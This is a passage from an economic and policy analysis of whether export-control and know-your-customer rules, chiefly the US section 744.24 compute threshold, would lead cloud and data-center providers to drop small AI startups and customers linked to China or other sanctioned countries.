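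Providers also have to keep monitoring customers after they sign up. Suppose a data center in Norway rents 600 H100s to a subsidiary of a Chinese company and 200 to a Norwegian startup. If the limit applies to all Chinese-owned customers combined, the data center needs no license, because the subsidiary uses only 9.5 million TPP. Then a Chinese group buys the startup. The total rises to about 12.7 million TPP, although neither customer has rented more chips. Banks also have to track changes in ownership, but a provider has to combine that information with a count of the chips each customer rents.

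The threshold also means that a provider can sometimes avoid checking its small customers. If a provider has 10,000 H100s, it might rent 9,500 of them to 20 large companies and the other 500 to thousands of small accounts. If it checks the large companies and finds that none has a parent in a listed country, it can't exceed the threshold even if every small customer is Chinese, because 500 H100s come to only 7.9 million TPP. A provider with fewer than 760 H100s in total is below the threshold whoever its customers are, as long as its data centers aren't linked to someone else's.

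Other sanctions and export rules still apply to some customers however little they rent, and the bureau may expect more diligence than this calculation requires. A large cloud company may also have far too many chips in small accounts to use this method. But section 744.24 differs in an important way from the 2024 proposal, which would have required a check on every foreign account. Under section 744.24, the most important checks are on the largest customers, who can best afford them and whom sales teams already know.

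Some providers have stricter duties because of the licenses they used to buy their chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the conditions for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The company receiving the chips has to run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures, and the license application must list remote users connected with any of eight named places. This explicit KYC duty is a condition of particular licenses and doesn't apply to the whole industry.

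Section 744.24 is therefore closer to the sanctions that BNP Paribas broke than to a bank's ordinary duty to identify its customers. It prohibits a particular kind of business unless the government allows it, and the checks are a way to comply with that prohibition. The evidence about sanctions is thus more relevant here than it would be for a simple identity rule, especially for companies whose ownership is hard to trace.

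### Penalties

A willful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty for each violation can reach the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. The bureau can also revoke licenses and ban a company from dealing in goods covered by American export controls.

The limit based on the value of the transaction matters most for a data center. Suppose a provider transfers 760 H100s, each worth $30,000, to a prohibited use. If the bureau based the penalty on the value of the chips, the maximum would be about $46 million, or almost three years of rent at the price assumed above. It would be much lower if the bureau counted only the rent the provider received from the customer. A provider that made an honest mistake and reported it would usually pay much less than the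 maximum.

Losing access to chips could be worse than a fine. The bureau says it may add people and companies involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them. A provider that can't buy new chips will soon have nothing competitive to rent out. In the formula for a bank's decision, F would then include much of the provider's future business, so even a small chance of punishment could outweigh what the provider earns from one customer.

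The 2024 proposal would have relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which has similar criminal penalties. The Act limits civil penalties to $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A provider could have broken the proposed rules by failing to verify the owner of even a $5 server, while under section 744.24 the same mistake normally matters only if the provider is already near the threshold.

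### The Remote Access Security Act

Section 744.24 doesn't seem to cover a provider that rents American chips in Virginia to a Chinese company. The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and this provider doesn't export any chips. The bureau also describes the rule's targets as overseas data centers. Its 2009 advice would still protect the provider's business, as long as no other restriction covers the customer.

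The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce change that. The bill would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can control under the Export Control Reform Act, so the department could require a license for the rental itself, wherever the chips are. It would also give the November rule a firmer legal basis if a company challenged it in court. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate, but it had not become law by the end of July.

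The bill doesn't specify which documents providers must collect or which customers they must check. Commerce would decide that later, so the bill's effect on small customers would depend mostly on whether Commerce set a threshold. If every Chinese-owned account needed a license, providers would have to ask who owns even their smallest customers.

The bill's definition of remote access includes access that is "negligent". It isn't clear what this would mean in practice, but negligence usually means a failure to take reasonable care. A provider might then be at fault for missing a warning sign that a careful competitor would have noticed, even if it hadn't deliberately ignored anything. This would be stricter than the knowledge standard in section 744.24, and providers, like the banks, would have to work out how much checking is enough. Commerce could settle this by listing the steps that count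 as reasonable care. Without such a list, a provider's safest course would be to refuse customers it can't easily check.

### India's identity rule

India has a much broader identification duty than the United States. In April 2022 its national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centers, cloud companies and providers of virtual private servers to record the validated name, address and contact details of every customer, along with who owns the customer and why it wants the service. Providers must keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves, and breaking the rules can bring up to a year in prison. The order sets no minimum amount of computing, so it covers a student with one small server as well as a company with thousands of AI chips.

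The same order applied to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and identity from the websites they visit. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and several other companies removed their servers from India in 2022 instead of keeping the records. They objected mainly because their customers paid them for privacy, so their departure is weak evidence of whether the checks were too expensive. They also kept their Indian customers, who could still connect through servers in other countries.

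## Whether compute providers would drop small AI startups

A compute provider can use the same test as a bank and keep a customer if what it earns from the rent (R) exceeds the cost of the checks (C) plus the expected penalty (p × F). A startup that rents even a few dozen AI chips passes this test easily, because it pays far more than a remittance shop pays a bank. The customers a provider would most likely drop are much smaller, such as students and companies trying out a service for a few hours. Startups that buy through resellers are also at risk.

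### A startup and a large developer

Suppose a startup rents 64 H100s for 60 days and a large developer rents 4,000 for a year. In the table, the price is the earlier $2.50 per chip-hour, and the provider keeps 20 percent of the rent after paying for chips, buildings, electricity and staff. Both figures are illustrative, since prices and margins vary widely.

| | Startup | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
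| Chip-hours | 92,160 | 35 million |
| Rent | $230,400 | $87.6 million |
| Left for the provider before checks | $46,080 | $17.5 million |
| Operations at 40 percent of top speed | 1.3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Total processing performance | 1 million | 63 million |

Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required the provider to check the startup if it was foreign. The largest civil penalty for skipping the check would have been twice the value of the transaction, or about $461,000. If the chance of that penalty is 1 in 1,000, it costs the provider $461 on average. The startup would then be worth serving unless its checks cost more than about $45,600. Commerce expected a check to cost $39, and even the most expensive bank reviews in the Fenergo survey cost $4,500.

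This result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. At $1.50 per chip-hour and a margin of 5 percent, the provider would still earn about $6,900 from the startup, more than the most expensive review would cost. With the original margin and a $500 check, fear of a fine would lead the provider to refuse the startup only if it put the chance of the maximum penalty as high as about 1 in 10.

If the duty applied only above a high threshold, the provider wouldn't have to check the startup, so the cost of checks would be no reason to drop it. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold near the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train and probably took around 2 × 10^25 operations. The startup would use about 1/150 of that computing. The large developer would be over the threshold, but the provider earns enough from it to pay for almost any investigation.

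A threshold could protect fewer startups over time. Egan and Heim expected the computing needed for training to keep doubling every six to 12 months. If the startup's needs grew that fast and the government never raised the threshold, the startup would reach it in roughly four to seven years.

### Customers too small to check

A provider needs a minimum amount of business from each customer to cover the fixed cost of a check. The table shows that minimum, assuming a margin of 20 percent.

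| Cost of one check | Rent needed to cover it | Time with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| $39 (Commerce's estimate) | $195 | 10 hours |
| $500 (cheapest bank review) | $2,500 | 5 days |
| $4,500 (most expensive bank review) | $22,500 | 47 days |

A student who rents one H100 for a weekend pays $120, of which the provider keeps $24. Even a $39 check would make the rental a loss unless the student came back. Many startups also begin with small orders, so a provider that refused small foreign accounts would lose some customers who would later have rented 64 chips.

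Providers would be most likely to drop free accounts, because these bring in no revenue to pay for a check. Commerce's definition of an IaaS product included free and trial offers. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include major American cloud companies, told Commerce that providers would have to withdraw many free security services that small businesses and civil society groups use. CCIA was arguing against the rule and gave no figures, but its prediction follows from the inequality. A provider might still pay to check a startup before giving it $100,000 in free credits, but it has much less reason to check everyone who wants a $50 trial.

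The possible penalty is also too large relative to the profit on tiny accounts. A customer with a $5-a-month server pays $60 a year, which earns the provider $12 at the same margin. If the provider sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $250,000 fine over that account, the expected penalty is $25, more than the profit. The remittance shop has the same problem, but here it affects ordinary web hosting more than AI.

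### When chips are scarce

A data center has a fixed number of chips, so a customer's value depends on who else wants those chips, whereas a bank can usually serve one more remittance shop without turning anyone else away.

If the startup's 64 chips would otherwise sit idle, refusing the startup saves the provider little except electricity, because it has already paid for the chips. Electricity might cost $13,000 over the two months, so the startup would be worth keeping unless its checks cost more than about $217,000. But if another customer is waiting who would pay the same price and doesn't need a check, the provider loses no money by refusing the startup, and would have a reason to prefer the other customer even if the startup's checks cost only $39.

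Small startups are most at risk of being dropped during a chip shortage, when providers would probably favor large, long contracts even without a KYC duty. If startups lost access after a new rule took effect during a shortage, researchers would have to separate the effect of the rule from that of the shortage.

### Penalties and what providers can see

Under a rule that only required them to verify customers' identities, compute providers would have less reason than banks to expect an inspection. Examiners visit banks regularly, while the Internet Infrastructure Coalition said the Commerce Department planned for two full-time employees to monitor compliance across the whole industry.

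Compute providers would face much the same uncertainty as banks about what the rules require. The Coalition complained that Commerce hadn't explained how much checking was enough for a low-risk service, or whether a provider could rely on a customer's own statement that it was American. Commerce has never fined a provider under such a rule, so providers have no record from which to estimate p. One badly designed sign-up form could produce the same violation on 1,000 accounts. If Commerce counted each account as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be at least $250 million.

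Banks and compute providers differ most in what they can see. ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, pointed out in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that banks see the content of transactions, while cloud companies generally don't see their customers' content. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

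A provider that only has to establish who its customers are avoids most of the monitoring that banks pay for. If it also has to report what customers do, it must rely on their word and may be blamed when they lie, which is why the Coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models.

Without seeing a small startup's code, a provider can often calculate that the startup isn't training a model that requires the 10^26 operations in President Biden's order. At the rate in the example, 64 H100s would need about 125 years to perform that many operations. Egan and Heim add that a provider knows which chips a customer ordered and how they are networked, which gives some indication of whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one.

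The Bank Secrecy Act also gives financial institutions a safe harbor, a legal protection that ITIF said cloud companies would lack. Without similar protection, a provider that has doubts about a startup may consider it safer to refuse the startup than to report it and risk a lawsuit.

### Resellers and marketplaces

Compute resembles banking most closely when a startup rents through a reseller, because the provider has to trust the reseller's checks.

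Under the 2024 proposal, a provider with evidence that a foreign reseller wasn't doing its identity checks would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. A startup renting chips through that reseller could then have lost them halfway through a 60-day job, even if it had passed every check. The provider might also have dropped the reseller earlier to save money. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a manager would need about three weeks to teach a provider's foreign resellers about the rule and help them set up their checks. At the hourly cost behind Commerce's $39 estimate, that comes to about $14,000. A provider with only one foreign reseller would have had to sell it about $70,000 of computing to earn this back.

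Unlike most respondent banks, resellers also have to worry that sharing customer information will lose them customers to their supplier. A correspondent bank in New York doesn't usually want to open accounts for islanders, but a cloud company may be glad to sell directly to a reseller's customers. The Coalition called customer information a highly guarded asset and warned that sharing it with suppliers could undercut resellers' business.

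Some online marketplaces make the customer even harder to identify because they match people who need computing with many small owners of machines. The Digital Chamber, a blockchain trade association, warned in *Comments on “E.O. 13984/E.O. 14110”* (2024) that decentralized providers may have no direct relationship with their customers and, where they do, are often too small to afford the checks. The association wanted an exemption for its industry, but a government would hesitate to grant one because buyers with something to hide would look for sellers that don't know their customers.

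Suppliers have reason to worry about intermediaries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. After a case like this, a supplier might avoid all small foreign intermediaries, including honest ones.

The consequences for customers would usually be milder than in banking. An islander whose bank loses its correspondent bank can't easily open an account in New York, but a startup whose reseller closes can often rent directly from the provider, though it may pay more and will have to pass the provider's own checks.

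### What makes a startup hard to verify

An established company can show a provider years of accounts, tax returns and contracts. A legitimate startup may be two months old, with a founder's apartment as its address and no customers, and a shell company set up to rent chips for somebody else could look much the same. Egan and Heim list an unclear source of funding among the possible signs of a high-risk customer. A young company funded by little-known investors could easily match that description.

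Foreign investors add more work. Suppose a Delaware startup sells 30 percent of its shares to a venture fund in the Cayman Islands. Under the 2024 proposal, a beneficial owner had to be an individual, so the provider would have had to find out who controlled the fund. When the startup issues new shares in its next funding round, the fund's stake falls to 24 percent, just below the 25 percent threshold, and a new investor may now be above it. The provider would have had to make the startup report each change and then verify the new owners.

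The Coalition said that providers rarely, if ever, ask about owners now, and that ownership information is often commercially sensitive. Egan and Heim were more optimistic because companies already have to give it to their banks. Their argument is convincing for startups, whose founders can probably find the documents in an hour, but the provider still has to decide whether the documents are genuine. ITIF noted that without widely available electronic identification, staff would have to check papers from many countries and in many languages by hand.

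The delay from a review could do more harm than its cost. Even the fastest bank reviews in the Fenergo survey took 31 days, and the startup needs its chips for only 60 days. If the provider kept 64 chips idle for a 31-day review, it would lose $119,000 in rent, far more than it would spend on the review. It would probably rent the chips to someone else, and the startup would have to wait. In 2024 Commerce asked for comments on whether providers should be able to give customers access before finishing the check. Allowing that would avoid most of this problem.

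Compute providers already have useful evidence of a customer's identity in its payment details. If a startup pays from a bank account in its own name, a bank has already checked who it is. This makes a false identity harder to maintain, although criminals can steal cards or pay through a front company. Payment details are less help to a startup that a bank has turned away, because the bank's refusal could lead a compute provider to refuse it too.

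### Competition for small customers

The free credits that some cloud companies give startups can pay off even if very few of them grow. If 1 startup in 100 grew into the large developer in the example, the startups' future business would be worth an average of $175,000 a year each to the provider. That is almost four times what the provider earns from a startup's current job.

This applies mainly to startups that a provider expects to grow. A small company that analyzes medical images and will never need more than 64 chips isn't worth much more to the provider than the rent it pays now. A provider may also hesitate to invest in a startup if it expects a larger competitor to win the account later.

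A refused startup may also have more alternatives than a refused bank customer. FATF's standards apply in most of the world, so an exporter that leaves one bank will face similar questions at the next. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said that cloud computing has no such international standards and that foreign providers generally don't verify customers' identities. A startup in Jakarta that failed an American company's check could therefore try a provider from another country. That option limits the harm to the startup but makes the American check less useful against customers with something to hide.

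### What companies told the government in 2024

Most of the large companies and trade groups that responded to Commerce's proposal wanted a narrower rule or none. Friedman (2024) reports in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". Microsoft had earlier called for customer checks in AI, so it apparently objected only to the proposal's breadth, and a targeted rule would also cost it less.

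Commerce received nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman. Amazon Web Services raised security concerns. The software trade group BSA wanted Commerce to focus on foreign ownership and reduce providers' costs.

CCIA preferred to let providers run their own programs against abuse, which would leave its members with more control. The proposal allowed exemptions for such programs, but CCIA objected that Commerce could withdraw an exemption at any time, with no right of appeal. CCIA expected many companies to pay for identity checks instead, even if they thought the checks didn't work.

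Voci called the checks "cost prohibitive", particularly for small businesses and new entrants. The Chamber wanted Commerce to drop them, or at least adjust them to each provider's size and risk. Its members include global cloud companies, which might gain customers if small competitors gave up. That makes the Chamber's concern for small firms a little more credible, although hardship for small businesses is also a popular argument with regulators.

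None of these groups speaks mainly for startups that rent chips. Providers and startups would both prefer cheaper checks, but they disagree about who should bear the burden of a doubtful case. A provider can protect itself by refusing the customer. A startup would rather have a clear list of documents that guarantees it an account, even if the list raises the provider's costs.

The industry's predictions are also weak evidence of de-risking because they are mostly about customers choosing to leave. ITIF and the Coalition expected foreign customers to leave American providers to avoid the checks. In that case, an American provider would lose foreign startups without having refused any.

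### Whether small providers would give up foreign business

A small provider's foreign customers might not bring in enough revenue to pay for a system to check them. One member of the Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up identity checks. Commerce expected a manager to design a program in about two weeks, at a cost of roughly $9,400.

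If the member is right and the provider spreads the $1 million over five years, then at a 20 percent margin it needs $1 million a year in foreign sales to cover the system. A provider with $600,000 in foreign sales would do better to give them up. If the system cost only $100,000, foreign sales of $100,000 a year would be enough. The higher estimate comes from one unnamed company that belongs to a group opposed to the rule, but Commerce's figure seems too low for a firm whose sign-up page has never handled identity documents.

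A provider would save money by refusing foreign customers only if it could identify them cheaply. If the Coalition was right that providers would have to verify everyone, a provider that served only Americans would need nearly the same system and would save little. If Commerce instead accepted a billing address and an American bank card as sufficient evidence that a customer was American, providers could easily refuse everyone else, so guidance meant to lower compliance costs could also make de-risking cheaper.

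The Bureau of Industry and Security considered exempting small providers but rejected the idea because attackers could use even a small company's servers. It proposed letting American resellers adopt their supplier's program instead of writing their own. IST, a security and technology think tank, studied a "consortium" approach through which providers might qualify for an exemption from the identity checks. Either arrangement could spread part of the fixed cost over more customers, which would weaken the large companies' advantage.

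If small providers did leave, foreign startups would depend more on the largest companies. The bureau already considered the market dominated by four large providers in 2024. These companies can afford the checks, but they have so many large customers that losing a startup with complicated paperwork might matter little to them.

The export rule in force since November 2026 affects small providers very differently because of its threshold of about 760 H100s. A provider with 3,000 H100s could rent 64 each to 11 startups whose ownership it couldn't fully trace. Even if all 11 had Chinese parent companies, they would use 11.1 million TPP, and the provider would need no license under section 744.24. A twelfth would take the total past the threshold, to just over 12 million TPP. If the bureau counts these customers' use together, the provider would have to find out who owns at least one of them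 or turn the twelfth away.

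## Whether compute providers would drop people and companies linked to disfavored countries

A startup that rents 64 chips can usually cover the cost of its own checks, so cost alone gives a provider little reason to refuse it. If a customer has links to China, Iran or Cuba, the provider may also fear breaking export or sanctions rules, and charging a higher fee doesn't remove that fear. Technology companies have worked under such rules for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

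### How online services treat sanctioned countries

Many websites use a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of web pages on servers around the world. Some of these networks let a site's owner block a whole country with one setting. McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *403 Forbidden*, carried out the first large study of this practice. They used computers in 177 countries to request the 10,000 most popular websites and looked for the error pages that delivery networks and cloud companies show to blocked visitors. These pages let them distinguish a site's own decision from government censorship.

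"403 Forbidden: A Global View of CDN Geoblocking" (2018) found that websites blocked visitors from nearly every country studied, most often those from Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia. Finance and banking sites blocked these countries especially often, probably because of sanctions. But the United States had lifted most of its sanctions on Sudan in October 2017, a year before the study appeared. Some export controls remained, which may explain some of the blocking, but some site owners may never have removed the block.

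*Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2024) reports that 546 of 10,000 popular domains tested, about 5 percent, blocked Cuban users. Of those 546, 88 percent gave no useful explanation. Some connections just failed, so a Cuban programmer might not know whether the site was broken or was blocking the whole country. Counts of complaints would miss most refusals of this kind.

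Blocking can also spread quickly. *Network Responses to Russia's Invasion of Ukraine in 2022* (Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2023) found 444 foreign websites, including news and educational sites, that blocked Russian users in the weeks after the invasion. Sanctions probably don't explain all the blocking, since some owners may have been protesting the war or trying to keep out hackers.

These studies count refusals but can't establish why each one happened. They are also a better guide to how compute providers would treat customers from some disfavored countries than from others. Cuban visitors bring most American websites almost no revenue, so a slight legal doubt is enough reason to block them. Chinese AI developers spend millions of dollars on computing, so a provider has good reason to find out what the law allows.

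However, many countries in Country Group D:5 are more like Cuba in this respect. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the group's members as of January 2025, including Haiti, Lebanon, Somalia and Zimbabwe. A cloud company that earns $20,000 a year in Haiti would probably rather block the country than pay a lawyer to study the rules.

### Slack, GitHub and Microsoft

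In December 2018, the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of some people who lived outside Iran but had connected from there, for example while visiting relatives. Slack said it had looked at where people connected from, not at their nationality. It apologized, restored accounts it had closed by mistake and said it would block connections from sanctioned countries without closing travelers' accounts. Slack had inferred where customers lived from where they connected, which was easy to check but wrong for the people most likely to have family in Iran.

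In July 2019, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, restricted users in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea and Crimea. They could still use public projects but lost access to private ones and to paid services. GitHub's chief executive said the company believed the law didn't allow it to warn them.

In January 2021, GitHub announced that it had a US Treasury license to offer its full service in Iran. If GitHub understood the law correctly, most of its earlier restrictions there were legally required and so were not de-risking. The license also shows that a company can sometimes get permission to serve people it would otherwise have to refuse. GitHub had to argue its case to the government for about two years, which a small company with a few hundred Iranian users would be very unlikely to do.

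The third case involves a large customer, Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds about 49 percent. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara in July 2025, and Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams accounts within days. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for the service and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the accounts about a week after suspending them.

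Microsoft acted against one company that the EU had named, so this wasn't de-risking as defined here. But it suggests that a provider may apply one government's rules to a customer in another country, then change its mind when the refusal starts to hurt its business. Nayara could threaten Microsoft with a lawsuit and bad publicity in a very large market, while GitHub's Iranian users had no comparable leverage.

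### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, stopped serving companies majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or other countries it doesn't serve. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

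No law required Anthropic to exclude companies under Chinese control. Anthropic said that these companies could face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help build competing ones. It had also campaigned for stricter export controls. The policy is still de-risking, since it excludes a class of lawful customers. But it doesn't show how a compute provider would respond to a KYC duty, because Anthropic wasn't responding to one and sells access to its models rather than compute.

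The case still suggests that a technology company considers it practical to refuse customers based on ownership as well as location. It also makes later evidence harder to interpret, because a company may give up a lot of revenue for its own reasons. If a compute provider drops all its Chinese-owned customers in 2027, researchers can't assume that section 744.24, the new US license requirement for overseas data centers, was the cause.

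### A limit that customers may have to share

The Bureau of Industry and Security hasn't settled whether each customer from a listed country gets its own allowance of about 760 H100s or they all share one, and the effect of section 744.24 on small customers depends on the answer.

If each customer has its own allowance, the limit gives a provider no reason to refuse small ones.

If Chinese-owned customers share one allowance, every chip rented to a small customer leaves fewer for a large one. The table compares three ways to use 704 H100s from that allowance for a year, assuming the earlier price of $2.50 per chip-hour, a 20 percent margin, and a cost of $4,500 to check each customer.

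| | One large customer | 11 startups that use their chips constantly | 11 startups that use their chips a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $15.4 million | $15.4 million | $3.9 million |
| Margin before checks | $3.08 million | $3.08 million | $0.77 million |
| Cost of checks | $4,500 | $49,500 | $49,500 |
| Left for the provider | $3.08 million | $3.03 million | $0.72 million |

The extra checks hardly matter. The provider has a strong reason to prefer the large customer only if the startups pay by the hour and leave their chips idle much of the time. The provider can rent the idle chips to somebody else, but the startups may still take up room under the limit, because the Bureau of Industry and Security may count all the chips customers are entitled to use rather than only those they are using at a given moment.

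The rule may also make this room more valuable. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent 4,000 chips in one place without a license might try to rent 700 from each of several data centers. If enough developers do this, they could outbid small Chinese-owned companies for the room that remains.

A provider that wants to go over the limit can apply for a license, but an application probably takes about as much work for a small customer as for a large one. If an application costs $50,000 in legal fees, a provider would pay that for a customer with 4,000 H100s that leaves it $17.5 million a year, but not for a startup that leaves it $46,080 over a 60-day job. A license that covered a group of small customers would solve this problem, if the bureau were willing to grant one.

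Fear of punishment could be a stronger reason to refuse these customers. A provider with 20,000 H100s keeps about $87.6 million a year at the same margin, but at most $3.3 million of that can come from customers under a shared limit. Suppose a violation would cut off the provider's access to new chips and cost it a year's margin. The provider would then do better to refuse all these customers if serving them raised the chance of that punishment by more than about 4 percentage points. For a single startup using 64 chips, the threshold is about 0.3 points, or 1 in 310.

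A provider that keeps good records and stays well below the limit could probably reduce the risk to that level. A provider that often can't tell who owns its customers may not be confident that it can. It would sensibly count customers it is unsure about towards the limit, so a French startup with an investor it can't identify would use up as much of the limit as a Chinese startup.

### Nationality, ownership and headquarters

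The test in Section 744.24 depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not on the nationality of the people who use the chips. A provider in a hurry might treat the two as the same.

| Customer | Does it count towards the limit? |
|---|---|
| Chinese researcher using a Dutch university's account | No |
| Singapore startup whose Chinese founder owns it and runs it from Singapore | No |
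| The same startup after it moves its headquarters to Shenzhen | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Hong Kong company | Yes |
| Chinese university | Probably |
| Malaysian campus of a Chinese university | Probably |

In the case of the researcher in Europe, the customer is the university, which has no parent company in China. A provider would gain nothing under section 744.24 by refusing the researcher. It might still hesitate, because other American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country. A compliance officer who knows those rules could easily assume that nationality matters under section 744.24 too.

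The answer could change if the researcher were only visiting from a university in Beijing and used the Dutch account for that university's work. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the rule covers computing provided to "or for" a company headquartered in a listed country. The provider would need to know who the work was for, and it can't learn that from a passport.

A founder's Chinese citizenship doesn't make a Singapore startup Chinese, but the compute provider still has to check whether the startup has a Chinese parent company. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that a similar test for chip exports applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate. CM Trade Law, a blog by lawyers at Crowell, advises exporters to trace customers' ultimate beneficial owners for this reason. A holding company in Hong Kong also counts as Chinese, because US export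 rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

Ownership is harder to judge when it is split. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30 percent of the startup and the founder owns the rest. Anthropic would refuse the startup because Chinese companies own 60 percent of it in total. Under section 744.24, the startup may have no Chinese parent, because neither company controls it alone. But the provider is supposed to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership, and it might find it easier to refuse the startup than to work out who controls it.

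A Chinese university isn't normally called a company, but the Bureau of Industry and Security also uses the broader word "entity" in its explanation, so it would be risky to assume that universities are exempt. But a professor in Shanghai who rents eight H100s uses only about 1 percent of the limit, so the rental alone doesn't require the provider to get a license under section 744.24. Some Chinese universities are on the Entity List, however, and other restrictions may apply to them.

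The test can produce odd results for branch campuses. China's Xiamen University has a campus near Kuala Lumpur. A Malaysian student there would probably count towards the limit when using the university's account, while a Chinese student at the University of Malaya would not. A provider that screened by passport would misclassify both students.

The provider may sometimes be unable to get the information it needs. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) discusses a separate US rule that extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own. The law firm warns that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining some of the ownership data they need. The same conflict could arise under section 744.24. A provider has a good reason to refuse a customer if it can't legally request the information and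 could be punished for guessing.

### The first responses in Southeast Asia

Many Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia, so the rule's effects should appear there early. On November 24, five days after the rule took effect, the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List because of suspected chip diversion.

Malaysia responded the same day. In *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, Tan (2026) reports that the country's investment agency would advise every data center operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. The seven included Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary that, according to The New York Times, had operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba.

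This advice calls for refusing seven named companies outright but leaves operators free to serve other Chinese customers within the law, so it is much narrower than refusing everyone with a Chinese parent company. It does seem to go further than the Entity List itself, which mainly restricts the supply of American goods and technology and doesn't generally prohibit renting someone office space.

Even a short list of names can cause confusion. The US listed three of the companies under Malaysia, but the Malaysian trade ministry said that one of them, the Indonesian subsidiary PT Megaspeed International, wasn't a Malaysian entity and didn't operate or rent a data center there. If two governments can disagree about which country a named company belongs to, a small provider tracing ownership by itself will probably make mistakes.

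Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status under US export controls. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was its largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit to China's 38 billion or so. The Malaysian government might therefore press data centers to be more cautious than the American rule requires, although its advice about the seven companies doesn't go that far.

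Singapore has so far taken a different approach. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that the government was talking to affected companies and looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for Singapore companies. Data centers there will have to audit their clients' direct and indirect ownership. If Singapore persuaded the United States to accept a list of trusted customers, providers would have less reason to refuse a local startup because of its founder's background.

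Singapore companies also face a problem unrelated to who owns them. American companies are exempt from the new licenses for shipping chips to Singapore, so a local provider may have fewer chips to rent, and a Singapore startup with no connection to China could pay more or have to depend on an American cloud company. The rule could therefore hurt lawful customers, but this isn't de-risking, because no provider has decided to refuse them.

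The financial effects are less certain. The head of a Malaysian property consultancy told Mustaffa that data center projects "could face trouble securing funding" if they relied heavily on Chinese clients or if it was unclear how they would meet the American rules. This is a property adviser's prediction and doesn't show that any bank has refused a loan. An unnamed source in Shanghai said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen", explaining that some operators had ordered large amounts of electricity in advance and set aside half the capacity for Chinese clients.

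If lenders become more cautious, they could cause de-risking even where the provider is willing to take the customer. A bank that doesn't want to study section 744.24 might make a loan conditional on the provider having no Chinese-owned customers. The provider would then refuse a Chinese-owned startup renting eight chips to protect a loan worth hundreds of millions of dollars. No lender appears to have announced such a condition, but researchers looking for spillover should check loan contracts as well as providers' policies.

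AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or canceled since the rule. Most of this was probably business that the US government wanted to stop. A customer renting 760 H100s pays about $16.6 million a year, so reaching the total would take about 150 such customers on five-year contracts. The total more likely comes from a few very large contracts.

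None of these reports describes a provider closing the accounts of small Chinese-owned customers as a group. But the rule has been in force for less than three weeks, and existing suppliers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. The studies of website blocking also suggest that small customers may lose access without any announcement.

### When spillover might be worth accepting

The rule is meant to make a Chinese AI company lose access to 4,000 chips if its provider has no license, but it isn't meant to make a Singapore startup lose access to 64 chips because its founder is Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the United States wants other countries to adopt American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes", so losing the startup's business goes against the government's own goal.

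Small lawful customers of Chinese-owned data centers and developers fall between these two cases. The government chose to leave them below the threshold, so providers that refuse them go beyond what it required. But it may not mind much if some do.

The security case for accepting some of this spillover is that a developer could combine many small accounts. One that wanted 4,000 H100s could try to rent them through 63 accounts with 64 chips each, all in the names of different companies. This would work badly for training a large model, because the chips need to exchange data very quickly, but much better for running a finished model, because each group of chips can answer different users' requests. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run their models overseas, so their overseas work would be the kind they could split across accounts.

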